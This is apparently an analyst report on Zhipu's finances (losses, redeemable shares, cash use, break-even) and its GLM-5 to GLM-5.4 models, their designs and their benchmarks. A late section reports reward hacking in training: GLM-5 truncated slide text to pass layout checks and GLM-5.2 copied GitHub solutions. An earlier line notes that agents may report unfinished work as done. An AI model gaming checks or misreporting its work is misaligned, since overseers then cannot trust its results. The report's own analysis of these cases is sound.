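The August ARR implies sales of only about RMB900 million a month, and even the strong last week of August implies only about RMB1.1 billion a month. Revenue per token was therefore at best about the same as in the second half of 2025, and probably lower, because both usage and monthly sales must have been above their half-year average by December.

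An average price can double without revenue per token doubling. If Zhipu averaged its models' list prices without weighting them by usage, a little-used expensive model would count as much as a popular cheap one. GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2. Before officially releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu offered it anonymously as "Ox-Alpha" on two outside platforms, where users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. Zhipu did not disclose whether the 40-fold figure includes that traffic or how much of the traffic was paid for.

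The mix of models could also have raised costs. If GLM-5 needs more computing per token than the models it replaced, Zhipu could charge more for it without earning a higher margin. The 80% saving might then apply to one model while the average token sold became more expensive to produce.

#### Discounts and subscriptions

Coding Plan users pay far less per token than API customers. Zhipu estimates that the full monthly allowance on plans sold before the July change would have cost 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices. Subscriptions can therefore account for a small share of revenue but a large share of computing. If they made up 12% of cloud revenue and subscribers paid a tenth of the API price per token, subscribers would use about 58% of all tokens.

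This helps explain why the cloud margin is low, but not why it barely rose. Coding Plan use grew 23-fold by the end of August, more slowly than the platform as a whole, so subscriptions probably became a smaller part of the traffic. Discounts may have held the margin down, because the ten largest customers probably took a growing share of the traffic, and buyers of that size can usually negotiate lower prices. Zhipu does not publish its contract prices.

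#### The cost of rented computers

"Cost per token" may also mean something narrower than the cost in the accounts. Better software might let a server produce five times as many tokens an hour, which would cut the cost of each by 80%. But the accounts will show the full saving only if the server stays busy and the rent doesn't change. Zhipu has to rent enough machines for the afternoon peak, and some of them may stand idle at night.

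Zhipu became more dependent on rented capacity in 2025, when it switched from leasing much of its equipment to mainly buying computing as a service. Its capital expenditure fell by 84% that year, to RMB74.7 million. In the first half of 2026, unpaid bills for computing services almost doubled to RMB1.43 billion, and advance payments for computing services and other items rose from RMB116 million to RMB1.24 billion. These sums show that the company was reserving a lot of capacity during a shortage, when suppliers can charge more. However, they also cover training, and an advance payment becomes a cost only when Zhipu uses what it has bought.

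Zhipu also reported another measure of efficiency: cloud revenue per yuan spent on computing, which rose about 14-fold from a year earlier. Cloud revenue rose 28-fold, so total spending on computing must have roughly doubled. Because that spending includes training, the ratio improves whenever sales grow faster than the training budget, even if each token costs as much to produce as before.

Zhipu has not explained how it weighted the average API price, or which models and chips the 80% saving applies to. Its accounts don't break down cloud costs into computing, staff and other items, or show separate margins for metered calls and the Coding Plan.

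## What the loss is made of

Most news reports gave Zhipu's 2025 loss as RMB4.72 billion, which is the net loss and includes every cost and gain in the accounts. Three other measures are smaller. The operating loss, which is mainly revenue minus the costs of delivery, research, selling and administration, was RMB3.79 billion. The adjusted loss was RMB3.18 billion, and Zhipu's operations used RMB2.25 billion in cash.

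In the table, subtracting the three items marked with a dash from the net loss gives the adjusted loss.

| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 2,538.4 | 3,786.8 | 1,899.2 | 2,146.6 |
| Net loss | 2,958.0 | 4,718.2 | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| – redeemable shares | 468.9 | 937.4 | 429.3 | 22.1 |
| – share-based pay | 23.6 | 558.3 | 158.9 | 85.8 |
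| – listing costs | 0 | 40.6 | 17.7 | 0 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,465.6 | 3,182.0 | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |
| Net loss per yuan of revenue (RMB) | 9.5 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

### Redeemable shares

Before the listing, Zhipu's private investors had the right to sell shares back to the company. A company can't refuse such a request, so accounting rules treat the shares as debt even though their holders own part of the business. The debt usually grows each year as the buy-back price rises, and the company records that growth as a loss.

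Suppose an investor pays RMB100 million for shares and can sell them back to the company for that sum plus 8% a year. After one year the company owes RMB108 million and records a loss of RMB8 million, although it has paid no cash. If the company then lists and the right lapses, the RMB108 million moves from debt to shareholders' equity, again without any payment.

Zhipu's charge for its redeemable shares doubled to RMB937.4 million in 2025, mainly because it had raised more money on the same terms. By 31 December the debt on these shares was RMB10.07 billion, which left Zhipu's liabilities RMB8.11 billion above its assets. Without that debt, the company would have had net assets of RMB1.96 billion.

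The investors' rights ended with the listing on 8 January 2026, and by 30 June Zhipu had net assets of RMB4.43 billion, an increase of RMB12.5 billion. About RMB10.1 billion of the increase came from reclassifying the redeemable shares. Nearly all the rest was the money raised in the listing minus the half-year loss.

Companies normally prepare accounts as a "going concern", on the assumption that they can pay their debts for at least another twelve months. Because Knowledge Atlas Technology had net liabilities, its directors had to justify that assumption in the 2025 accounts. They cited the end of the buy-back rights, the RMB4.52 billion raised in the listing, their cash forecast for 2026 and RMB5.24 billion of unused bank facilities.

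### Share-based pay and the wider loss

Share-based pay, which gives employees shares or rights to shares instead of cash, rose from RMB23.6 million in 2024 to RMB558.3 million in 2025. It takes no cash out of Zhipu, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

Excluding the redeemable shares and listing costs from the adjusted loss is reasonable, because neither will recur. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because Zhipu recorded another RMB85.8 million of it in the first half of 2026 and will probably keep paying staff this way.

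Redeemable shares and share-based pay, neither of which used any cash, accounted for RMB1,003 million (57%) of the RMB1,760 million increase in Zhipu's net loss. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributed the wider loss primarily to research and development, as the company did. Research spending rose by RMB985 million, but some of that increase was share-based pay.

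### How much cash Zhipu used

Operations used RMB2,246 million of cash in 2025, almost the same as the RMB2,245 million in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). They used RMB68 million in 2022 and RMB648 million in 2023.

Cash use was flat in 2025 largely because Zhipu had not yet paid many of its bills. The amount it owed suppliers and others rose RMB743 million. It also took in about RMB219 million that it had yet to count as income, including advance payments from customers. Slower collection from customers and a build-up of unfinished work offset part of this. Without these timing effects, operations would have used about RMB2.95 billion, 31% more than in 2024, when such effects cancelled out. The adjusted loss rose by a similar 29%.

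Zhipu's largest group of creditors was its suppliers of computing power. It owed them RMB727.3 million at the end of 2025, up from RMB269.5 million a year earlier, and expected to pay the debt within a year.

| RMB million | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 2,259.1 | 3,993.7 |
| Bank loans | 689.5 | 2,224.8 |
| Cash minus bank loans | 1,569.7 | 1,768.9 |

Zhipu used roughly RMB4.1 billion in the first half of 2026, including about RMB0.36 billion on two acquisitions. This is an estimate from the balance sheets, because the interim announcement has no cash flow statement. The listing brought in about RMB4.3 billion after costs, but cash minus bank loans rose by only RMB0.2 billion over the period.

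The total is about twice the adjusted loss for the period. Zhipu's advance payments, mostly for computing, grew by about RMB430 million more than its unpaid computing bills. Customers owed it about RMB480 million more than in December. "Other non-current assets" rose by a further RMB714 million, which the company did not explain. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about six months, but Zhipu raised much more in July.

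### Research, computing and staff

Zhipu spent RMB3.18 billion on research and development in 2025, 4.4 times its revenue. It also spent RMB391 million on selling and marketing and RMB505 million on administration. The adjusted loss was, by coincidence, also RMB3.18 billion.

The results announcement doesn't divide research spending between people and computers, but the total pay bill limits how much could have gone to people. Zhipu had 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025 and spent RMB1.36 billion on pay that year, including shares. Even if all of them had worked in research, at least RMB1.82 billion of the research budget, or 57%, would have gone on other things, probably mostly computing.

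Computing must also account for most of the increase since then. Research spending in the first half of 2026 was RMB537 million higher than a year earlier, while the total pay bill fell by RMB18 million. The number of permanent employees fell from 1,094 to 981 over those six months, though it was still higher than in June 2025, when it was 883. Zhipu attributed the higher research spending to training its models.

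#### Why capital spending fell by 84%

Zhipu's capital expenditure fell from RMB462.3 million to RMB74.7 million in 2025, even though it needed much more computing power, because it switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service.

A lease gives a company control of particular machines for a fixed term, and accounting rules treat them much as if the company had bought them. They count as capital expenditure at the start, and their cost enters the loss gradually as depreciation. Under a service contract, the supplier keeps control, and Zhipu records the fees as a cost in the period when it uses the machines.

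If the company leased a computing cluster for three years at RMB100 million a year, it would report nearly RMB300 million of capital expenditure in the first year and none in the next two. If it bought the same computing as a service, it would report no capital expenditure. Either way, the computing would add about RMB100 million to its costs each year.

Leasing also explains why Zhipu's cash payments for equipment were much smaller than its reported capital expenditure. Stock Analysis puts the payments at RMB126 million in 2024 and RMB11 million in 2025.

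Capital expenditure rose again, to RMB390.6 million, in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it came from buying Beijing Hongzuan, a company that owned RMB360 million of property, plant and equipment and little else.

### Did the loss narrow in 2026?

The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* includes "Narrowing Loss" in a heading. The net loss fell by 12.1% from a year earlier, but the adjusted loss coincidentally rose by the same percentage.

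The charge for redeemable shares fell by RMB407 million because it covered only the first days of January, before the listing. Share-based pay and listing costs together fell by RMB91 million. These reductions totalled RMB498 million, but the rest of the loss grew by RMB212 million, so the net loss fell by RMB286 million. The net loss would have risen if the charge for redeemable shares had not changed.

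Gains unrelated to selling models reduced the adjusted loss. Zhipu's share of profits at associates (companies in which it holds a significant minority stake) rose from RMB14 million to RMB144 million, and gains on its financial investments rose from RMB10 million to RMB50 million. Without these two items, the adjusted loss would have risen by about 22%. The operating loss, which excludes both but includes share-based pay, rose by 13%.

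Loss per share also fell, from RMB6.23 to RMB4.67, but only because the average number of ordinary shares rose from 159.5 million to 432.4 million. That increase came largely from the redeemable shares becoming ordinary ones. The total loss attributable to ordinary shareholders roughly doubled, from RMB993 million to RMB2,021 million.

Zhipu's claim is stronger when it compares the loss with revenue. The company lost RMB9.50 for each yuan of revenue in 2024, RMB6.50 in 2025 and RMB2.20 in the first half of 2026. The latest ratio was down 82% from 12.4 a year earlier, or 78% using the adjusted loss. Zhipu described this as a narrowing of "4.7 times", which is odd because a positive number can't shrink by more than 100%.

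### What it would take to break even

Zhipu's gross margin was 26.4% in the first half of 2026, so each RMB100 of sales left RMB26.40 for research and other running costs. Research cost RMB2.13 billion in those six months. At that margin, Zhipu would have needed about RMB8.1 billion of revenue to cover research alone, eight and a half times its actual revenue.

The table shows how the answer changes with the margin. The last column adds the RMB281 million that Zhipu spent on selling and administration.

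| Gross margin | Half-year revenue to cover research (RMB billion) | Half-year revenue to cover research, selling and administration (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4% (actual) | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 40% | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Sales have grown quickly since June. Zhipu's August ARR implies about RMB900 million a month, or RMB5.4 billion over half a year. At the first-half margin, that would cover two thirds of first-half research spending. The company's target for the end of 2026 implies about RMB10.1 billion per half-year, enough to cover all three kinds of cost.

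That result depends on Zhipu booking all of those sales as revenue and keeping its spending at the first-half level. Research spending rose by a third in the year to June 2026. If it rose by another third, the break-even point would move to about RMB11.8 billion per half-year, above the target. Of all the inputs to the calculation, a better margin would help most. At 40%, Zhipu could cover the extra research spending and break even at about RMB7.8 billion.

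### The case for spending ahead of profit

Zhipu's managers argue that revenue follows better models. In the interim announcement they wrote that every sharp rise in revenue had come after an improvement that let customers use the models for new kinds of work. By their own rough estimate, which they warned investors not to rely on, the world spends about US$500 billion a year on software development and US$5 trillion on other knowledge work. If a model could take over a small part of that work, a few billion yuan would be a modest amount to spend on research.

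The accounts give this argument some support, because costs other than research have grown much more slowly than sales. Selling and marketing cost more than Zhipu's revenue in 2024, but 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

On the March results call, the company also said that gross profit had begun to cover selling and administrative costs, excluding share-based pay, according to Dolphin Research. That can't be true of 2025 as a whole, because gross profit was RMB297 million and those costs would have been at least RMB338 million even if all the share-based pay had gone to sales and administrative staff. It may have been true of the second half. In the first half of 2026, gross profit was RMB252 million and selling and administrative costs, including share-based pay, were RMB281 million, so the business is now near break-even apart from research.

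The older of sceptics' two main worries is about on-premises work, which needs a lot of labour. In a commentary on the 2025 results, Dolphin Research noted that investors had long doubted whether on-premises customers would renew, and had been reluctant to value the company highly until demand for agents took off. Dolphin Research itself treated everything else as secondary to the March ARR. The doubt about renewals matters less now that most revenue comes from the cloud, although cloud customers can leave more easily.

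The more serious objection is that research at Zhipu is a running cost. The company released six versions of its main model in about 11 months. If it stopped releasing new ones, its customers could soon find a better model elsewhere, so it can't treat today's research budget as a one-off investment and wait for the returns.

For Zhipu to become profitable, its gross profit has to grow by more yuan than its research spending does. Its loss can shrink relative to revenue without this happening. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, gross profit rose by RMB156 million, while research spending rose by RMB537 million, about 3.4 times as much.

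## GLM-5, the model the company is betting on

Zhipu designed GLM-5, its February 2026 flagship, for programming and for long tasks in which a model operates other software. By late November, the company had added GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4.

Zhipu and Tsinghua University described GLM-5's design in a technical report listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers. In it, they rated GLM-5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

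### Mixture of experts

GLM-5 passes text through 78 layers, each of which refines the model's internal description of every token. In the first three, every token uses all of the layer's parameters, as in a "dense" model. The other 75 use a mixture of experts. Each of these layers has 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. The token then goes through the eight highest-scoring experts and one more that all tokens share.

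GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them, or 5%, to process each token. It therefore needs about as much computing per token as a dense model with 40 billion parameters. All of its experts still have to stay loaded in memory, because the next token may use any of them. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 744 gigabytes, far more than a single AI processor can hold.

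GLM-4.5, from the previous generation, had 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion were active. For GLM-5, Zhipu doubled the total but raised the number of active parameters by only a quarter.

### Sparse attention

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, for example by connecting a variable in a program to the line that defines it. Normally the model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the work. An input of 128,000 tokens requires about 8.2 billion comparisons in each layer.

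GLM-5 uses a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek developed. A small component called an indexer first scores each earlier token for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. For the same input, the model makes about 260 million full comparisons per layer.

*LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training models with very long inputs, gives the indexer's formula. The score of an earlier token *s* for the current token *t* is

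I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

The current token has 32 query vectors, q, each with a weight, w, and the earlier token has one key vector, k. The product of a query and a key is large when the two match well. The formula replaces negative products with zero before adding up the 32 results.

These scores take little computation, but the indexer still has to scan the whole input, so the total computation for attention falls by much less than a factor of thirty. Zhipu estimates that sparse attention cuts it by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long inputs.

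In the GLM-5 report, Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction", but its own tests don't quite support this. It compared two versions of the base model on four tests with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The sparse version did better on two and equally well on one, but scored 63.0 to the other version's 66.3 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. That drop is small given that the method halves the cost.

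Zhipu added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. After a short warm-up, the switch took only about 20 billion tokens of further training, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion.

### Training data and stages

Zhipu trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. The first 27 trillion came from web pages, code, books and papers, with an emphasis on code and reasoning. Zhipu used the rest to extend the length of input the model could handle, first to 32,000 tokens, then 128,000, then 200,000. This later data included about ten million examples from software projects, each pairing an issue (a bug report or request) with the code change a programmer proposed in response.

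Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. GLM-5 first learned from example answers, then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, covering reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Because learning one skill can damage another, Zhipu finished by training the model to imitate its earlier versions on the tasks each had specialised in.

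For the reasoning round, Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as the American GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

#### Learning from software tasks

Reinforcement learning on code needs tasks that a computer can grade. Zhipu built more than 10,000 of them from real issues in thousands of software projects, in nine programming languages. Each task includes a working copy of the project and two sets of tests. The first set fails until the model fixes the issue. The second passes from the start and must still pass afterwards, so the model gets no reward for a fix that breaks something else.

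The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares each result with the group's average. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every result equals the average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

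Some attempts take far longer than others, and a system that waits for the slowest leaves expensive processors idle. Zhipu therefore trains the model asynchronously, using its own software framework, slime. One group of processors generates attempts continuously. A second group updates the model as soon as enough finished attempts arrive, and periodically sends the new parameters back to the first.

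The drawback is that a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and end under another. Zhipu discards attempts that started too many versions ago. For each token in the remaining attempts, it divides the token's probability under the current model by its probability under the version that generated it. If the ratio is too far from 1, Zhipu leaves the token out of training. It also excludes attempts that failed only because the test environment crashed.

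### Agentic engineering in one task

Zhipu contrasts "vibe coding", in which a person prompts a model to write code, with "agentic engineering", in which the model itself plans, writes and corrects the code. One test task that illustrates the difference is to build an online drawing tool with a white canvas, a brush, an eraser and a save button, using React, a popular toolkit for web pages.

Someone vibe coding a drawing tool might ask for the canvas, try it in a browser, report that the brush doesn't work, and then ask for the eraser. An agent receives the whole request at once. It looks through the project folder, decides which parts the tool needs, writes the files and tries to build the program. If the build fails, it reads the error message, edits the code and tries again. It returns to the person when the work is done, though it may report the tool as finished when it isn't.

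To mark the result, Zhipu's test system builds the project and hands it to a second agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. This agent picks a brush colour, drags the mouse across the canvas, erases part of the drawing and clicks "Save". It then marks each of the three requirements as a pass or a fail. When human experts marked 130 such requirements, they agreed with the agent on 94%.

GLM-5 met 71.0% of the requirements in the React tasks but completed 34.6% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 met 70.7% and completed 39.7%. The gap in completed tasks was wider for web pages built instead with plain HTML, where GLM-5 completed 38.9% and Opus 52.2%, and with the Vue toolkit, where GLM-5 completed 32.7% and Opus 46.9%. A customer who wants to hand over a whole job will care most about these completion rates. Opus also did better on chains of dependent changes, where an early mistake can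 break later steps, scoring 61.6% to GLM-5's 52.3%.

### Did GLM-5 match its American rivals?

The table shows a selection of the scores that Zhipu published with GLM-5. The last column names whoever ran the test on GLM-5.

| Benchmark | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs, %) | 77.8 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 80.0 | Zhipu |
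| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work, %) | 56.2 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 54.0 | Zhipu |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 | Zhipu |
| BrowseComp, with context management (web research, %) | 75.9 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 | Zhipu |
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools, %) | 67.8 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 68.0 | Zhipu |
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a simulated business, final balance) | $4,432 | $4,967 | $5,478 | $3,591 | Andon Labs |
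| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, rating) | 1,409 | 1,400 | 1,201 | 1,462 | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-rebench (fixing recent bugs, %) | 42.1 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 51.7 | SWE-rebench |

Zhipu's main comparison table has 21 rows and includes all the benchmarks above except SWE-rebench. GLM-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 11 of the 21 rows, Gemini 3 Pro in 14 of the 20 where both had scores, and GPT-5.2 in 7 of 17. Its clearest lead was in web research. It trailed Opus 4.5 in all five coding rows, although Zhipu sells the model mainly to programmers.

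Two of the comparisons favor GLM-5 because the models took different versions of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5 scored 50.4% with tools and the American models scored 43–46%, but GLM-5 answered only the text questions while the others took the full set. Zhipu also wrote that GLM-5 overtook Opus on Terminal-Bench after Zhipu corrected some ambiguous instructions, but this compares GLM-5's 60.7% on the corrected test with Opus's 59.3% on the original.

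SWE-rebench is the most useful check on the coding claim. SWE-bench Verified is an old public test, so its problems may be in the models' training data, whereas SWE-rebench keeps adding new ones. On the January 2026 set, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and its predecessor GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. With five tries at each problem, GLM-4.7 solved 56.3% and GLM-5 solved 50.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified but 4.6 points above it on SWE-rebench.

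Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released by the time the GLM-5 report appeared, came first in the same ranking with 52.9%, almost 11 points above GLM-5.

GLM-5 did better in other outside evaluations. It scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. It was the first model with open weights to reach 50. GLM-5 was also the highest-ranked open model on LMArena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

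GLM-5 was the best open model at its release and roughly matched Opus 4.5 on a broad benchmark average. The claim that it matched GPT-5.2 is weaker, and it was clearly behind the newest Claude in coding.

### From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.1 followed in April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, its configuration file matches GLM-5's except for a software version number, so the improvement came from training. Zhipu designed the model to work on one task for up to eight hours, trying an approach, measuring the result and adjusting its approach, as *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* describes.

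In one test, models had to make programs run faster on graphics processors. GLM-5 stopped making progress early, while GLM-5.1 kept improving the programs for much longer. It still finished behind Claude Opus 4.6, which made the programs 4.2 times as fast, The Decoder reported.

In June, GLM-5.2 raised the maximum input from about 200,000 tokens to a million. Zhipu presents this in its release notes, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, as a way to sustain long jobs. At that length, even the indexer takes a lot of computation if it runs in every layer, because it scans the whole input each time. GLM-5.2 runs it in only 21 of the 78 layers, and the other 57 reuse the selection from a nearby layer.

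An experiment on GLM-5 had already suggested that this would do little harm. *IndexCache* (2026) describes removing half the indexers without retraining the model, after a search for those whose removal would affect it least. The average score on five long-input tests rose from 78.4 to 78.7 with half the indexers left, and was 78.0 with a quarter left.

#### What changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

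In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of post-training more clearly than usual, since new versions often change size, data and design at the same time. The scores below come from Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best US model | Best other Chinese model |
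|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 88.3 (Kimi K3) |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 67.5 (Kimi K3) |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 (Claude Fable 5) | 83.3 (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) |
| Toolathlon Verified (using tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 76.5 (Kimi K3) |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 (Claude Fable 5) | 46.7 (Kimi K3) |
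| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 28.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27.6 (Kimi K3) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.0 (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,743 (Claude Fable 5) | 1,739 (Qwen3.8-Max) |

Post-training alone nearly doubled the AutomationBench score and added about 20 points on DeepSWE. Zhipu can therefore improve its product substantially without training a new base model. The card doesn't give the cost of the extra post-training. It also omits the number of tokens each model used per task, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, which costs more to run.

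GLM-5.3 had the highest score in three of the eight rows, and GPT-5.6 Sol in four. Zhipu ran most of these tests itself, but Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA v2, where GLM-5.3 came first. GLM-5.3 trailed all three American models on Toolathlon, which Zhipu ran through the benchmark's official evaluation service.

The cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash is "natively multimodal", according to the cloud company Vultr, meaning that it handles more than text. The full GLM-5.3 does not.

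### GLM-5.4 and its repeated layers

GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, accepts images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Its new design, the "Loop Transformer", runs some of the model's layers twice.

*GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes the mechanism. A token passes once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28 and once through the last 24. This gives 26 + 56 + 24 = 106 steps, up from 78, with about the same 750 billion parameters. The model does roughly a third more computation per token but needs little extra memory. Zhipu reasons that large software projects and long chains of argument need more computation per token, but not necessarily more stored knowledge.

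At first, running trained layers a second time made the numbers inside the model grow with each pass, until the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. So Zhipu added a gate that controls how much of each pass's result the model keeps. To save memory and time, the second pass reuses the first pass's selection of relevant tokens and stores only a window of 128 tokens of its own.

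Zhipu tested the idea on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, comparing versions with and without the loop. The looped version scored higher on all five benchmarks, including AIME25, a mathematics competition (30.4% against 19.2%), and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test (75.1% against 71.7%). It also wrote shorter answers. But it had received about 10% more training computation, and gains from such a low starting point may shrink in a model 25 times the size.

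Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is on a par with models of two to three trillion parameters. Maier points out that the company released no benchmark scores that would let anyone check this. In its developer documentation, Zhipu reports that GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of contests against GLM-5.3, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. It did not disclose the tasks, how many there were or how it judged the results.

Early users complain mainly that GLM-5.4 is slow. Luo (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reports that Zhipu acknowledged the model slips easily into very long reasoning but said that this keeps improving the results. In one outside coding test that Maier cites, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competitor when both used maximum effort. TMTPost's reviewer, a heavy user of GLM-5.3-Flash, also found that GLM-5.4 reasoned at length and worked slowly (*实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*). Long reasoning uses more computing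 power, which Zhipu has often been short of, but the company still gave most Coding Plan subscribers one and a half times their usual allowance for the new model.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab is also trying loops. Three days earlier it had released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. GLM-5.4's pelican was recognisable, but the bicycle didn't look as if it could steer, and the drawings were about as good as GLM-5.3's.

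### Where the models stand in December 2026

GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's newest flagship, but its weights are not yet public, so GLM-5.3 is still the strongest GLM model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was the leading open model in the middle of the year, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August, GLM-5.3's results were close to those of the best closed models at the time and about level with those of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot have since released newer models.

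Without independent scores, it is uncertain whether GLM-5.4 has kept up. The day before its release, the technology news site Kuai Keji expected it to clearly improve on GLM-5.3 but not to pass the leading American models (*憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到*, 2026). The site thought GLM-5.5, a model with more than three trillion parameters that it expected in December, might match them in some uses. GLM-5.5 would also show whether Zhipu can afford to train and run a model four times as large as GLM-5.

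### Cheating in training and cybersecurity

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, because training rewards whatever passes the test. While learning to make presentation slides, GLM-5 cut off text that didn't fit, which satisfied the layout rules but spoiled the slide, so Zhipu changed the software that measured the layout. GLM-5.2 looked up finished solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub more often than GLM-5.1 had, so Zhipu added a filter for suspicious actions and a second model to judge them. When that model confirmed a shortcut, the system blocked it and returned dummy data so that training could continue.

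Cybersecurity is a larger concern, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Zhipu wrote in the *GLM-5.3* model card that this ability developed faster than expected during post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws, which is closer to an actual attack than finding them. Zhipu published the weights anyway, and users downloaded them about 410,000 times in a month. Any limits Zhipu places on its own service don't apply to those copies.

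The company was more cautious with GLM-5.4. It opened the model to Coding Plan subscribers straight away but held back the ordinary API until it had completed a safety assessment, and it plans to publish the weights only after "necessary safety hardening". But Willison bought a subscription and called GLM-5.4 from his own software on the day of its release, because the subscription's access key worked with the same programming interface that API customers use.

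## Domestic chips and how far the company relies on them

Domestic chips are AI processors, such as Huawei's Ascend, designed by Chinese companies. A company can rely on them in three ways. It can adapt a model's software to run on them, even if hardly anyone uses that version. It can serve most of its users from them, which takes a large supply of chips that work reliably under load. Or it can train a model on them, which is hardest because thousands of chips have to exchange results and stay synchronized for weeks.

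| Claim | GLM-5 in March 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| The model can run on domestic chips | Yes, on chips from seven makers | Yes |
| Domestic chips serve most of its users | No evidence | Yes for GLM-5.3-Flash, unknown for other models |
| Zhipu trained it on domestic chips | No evidence | No evidence |

The seven makers are Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Zhipu named them in the GLM-5 technical report but described the work in detail only for Huawei's chips.

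In March, Zhang Peng told reporters that Zhipu was speeding up its use of domestic chips, but he did not say what share of users they served. Zhipu later wrote in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* that GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model for which it had "fully deployed" a domestic cluster to handle very heavy traffic. GLM-5 therefore probably still ran partly on foreign chips in March. Zhipu also called domestic chips "a primary" resource for inference, which does not rule out its using others.

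The claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips seems to come from a misreading. An article on Hugging Face attributes it to Reuters, but when the model came out, Reuters reported only that Zhipu had developed it using domestic chips "for inference".

Zhipu's technical report doesn't name the training hardware, but at least some of the training probably took place on Nvidia chips. According to the report, Zhipu tried a version of one operation written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, during reinforcement learning, and the model's performance collapsed within a few training steps. Engineers normally run CUDA code on Nvidia chips, but some Chinese makers offer software for running adapted CUDA code on their own chips, so this isn't proof.

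### The Entity List and the February shortage

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers Zhipu and nine related companies in five Chinese cities. The department said they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. The government committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

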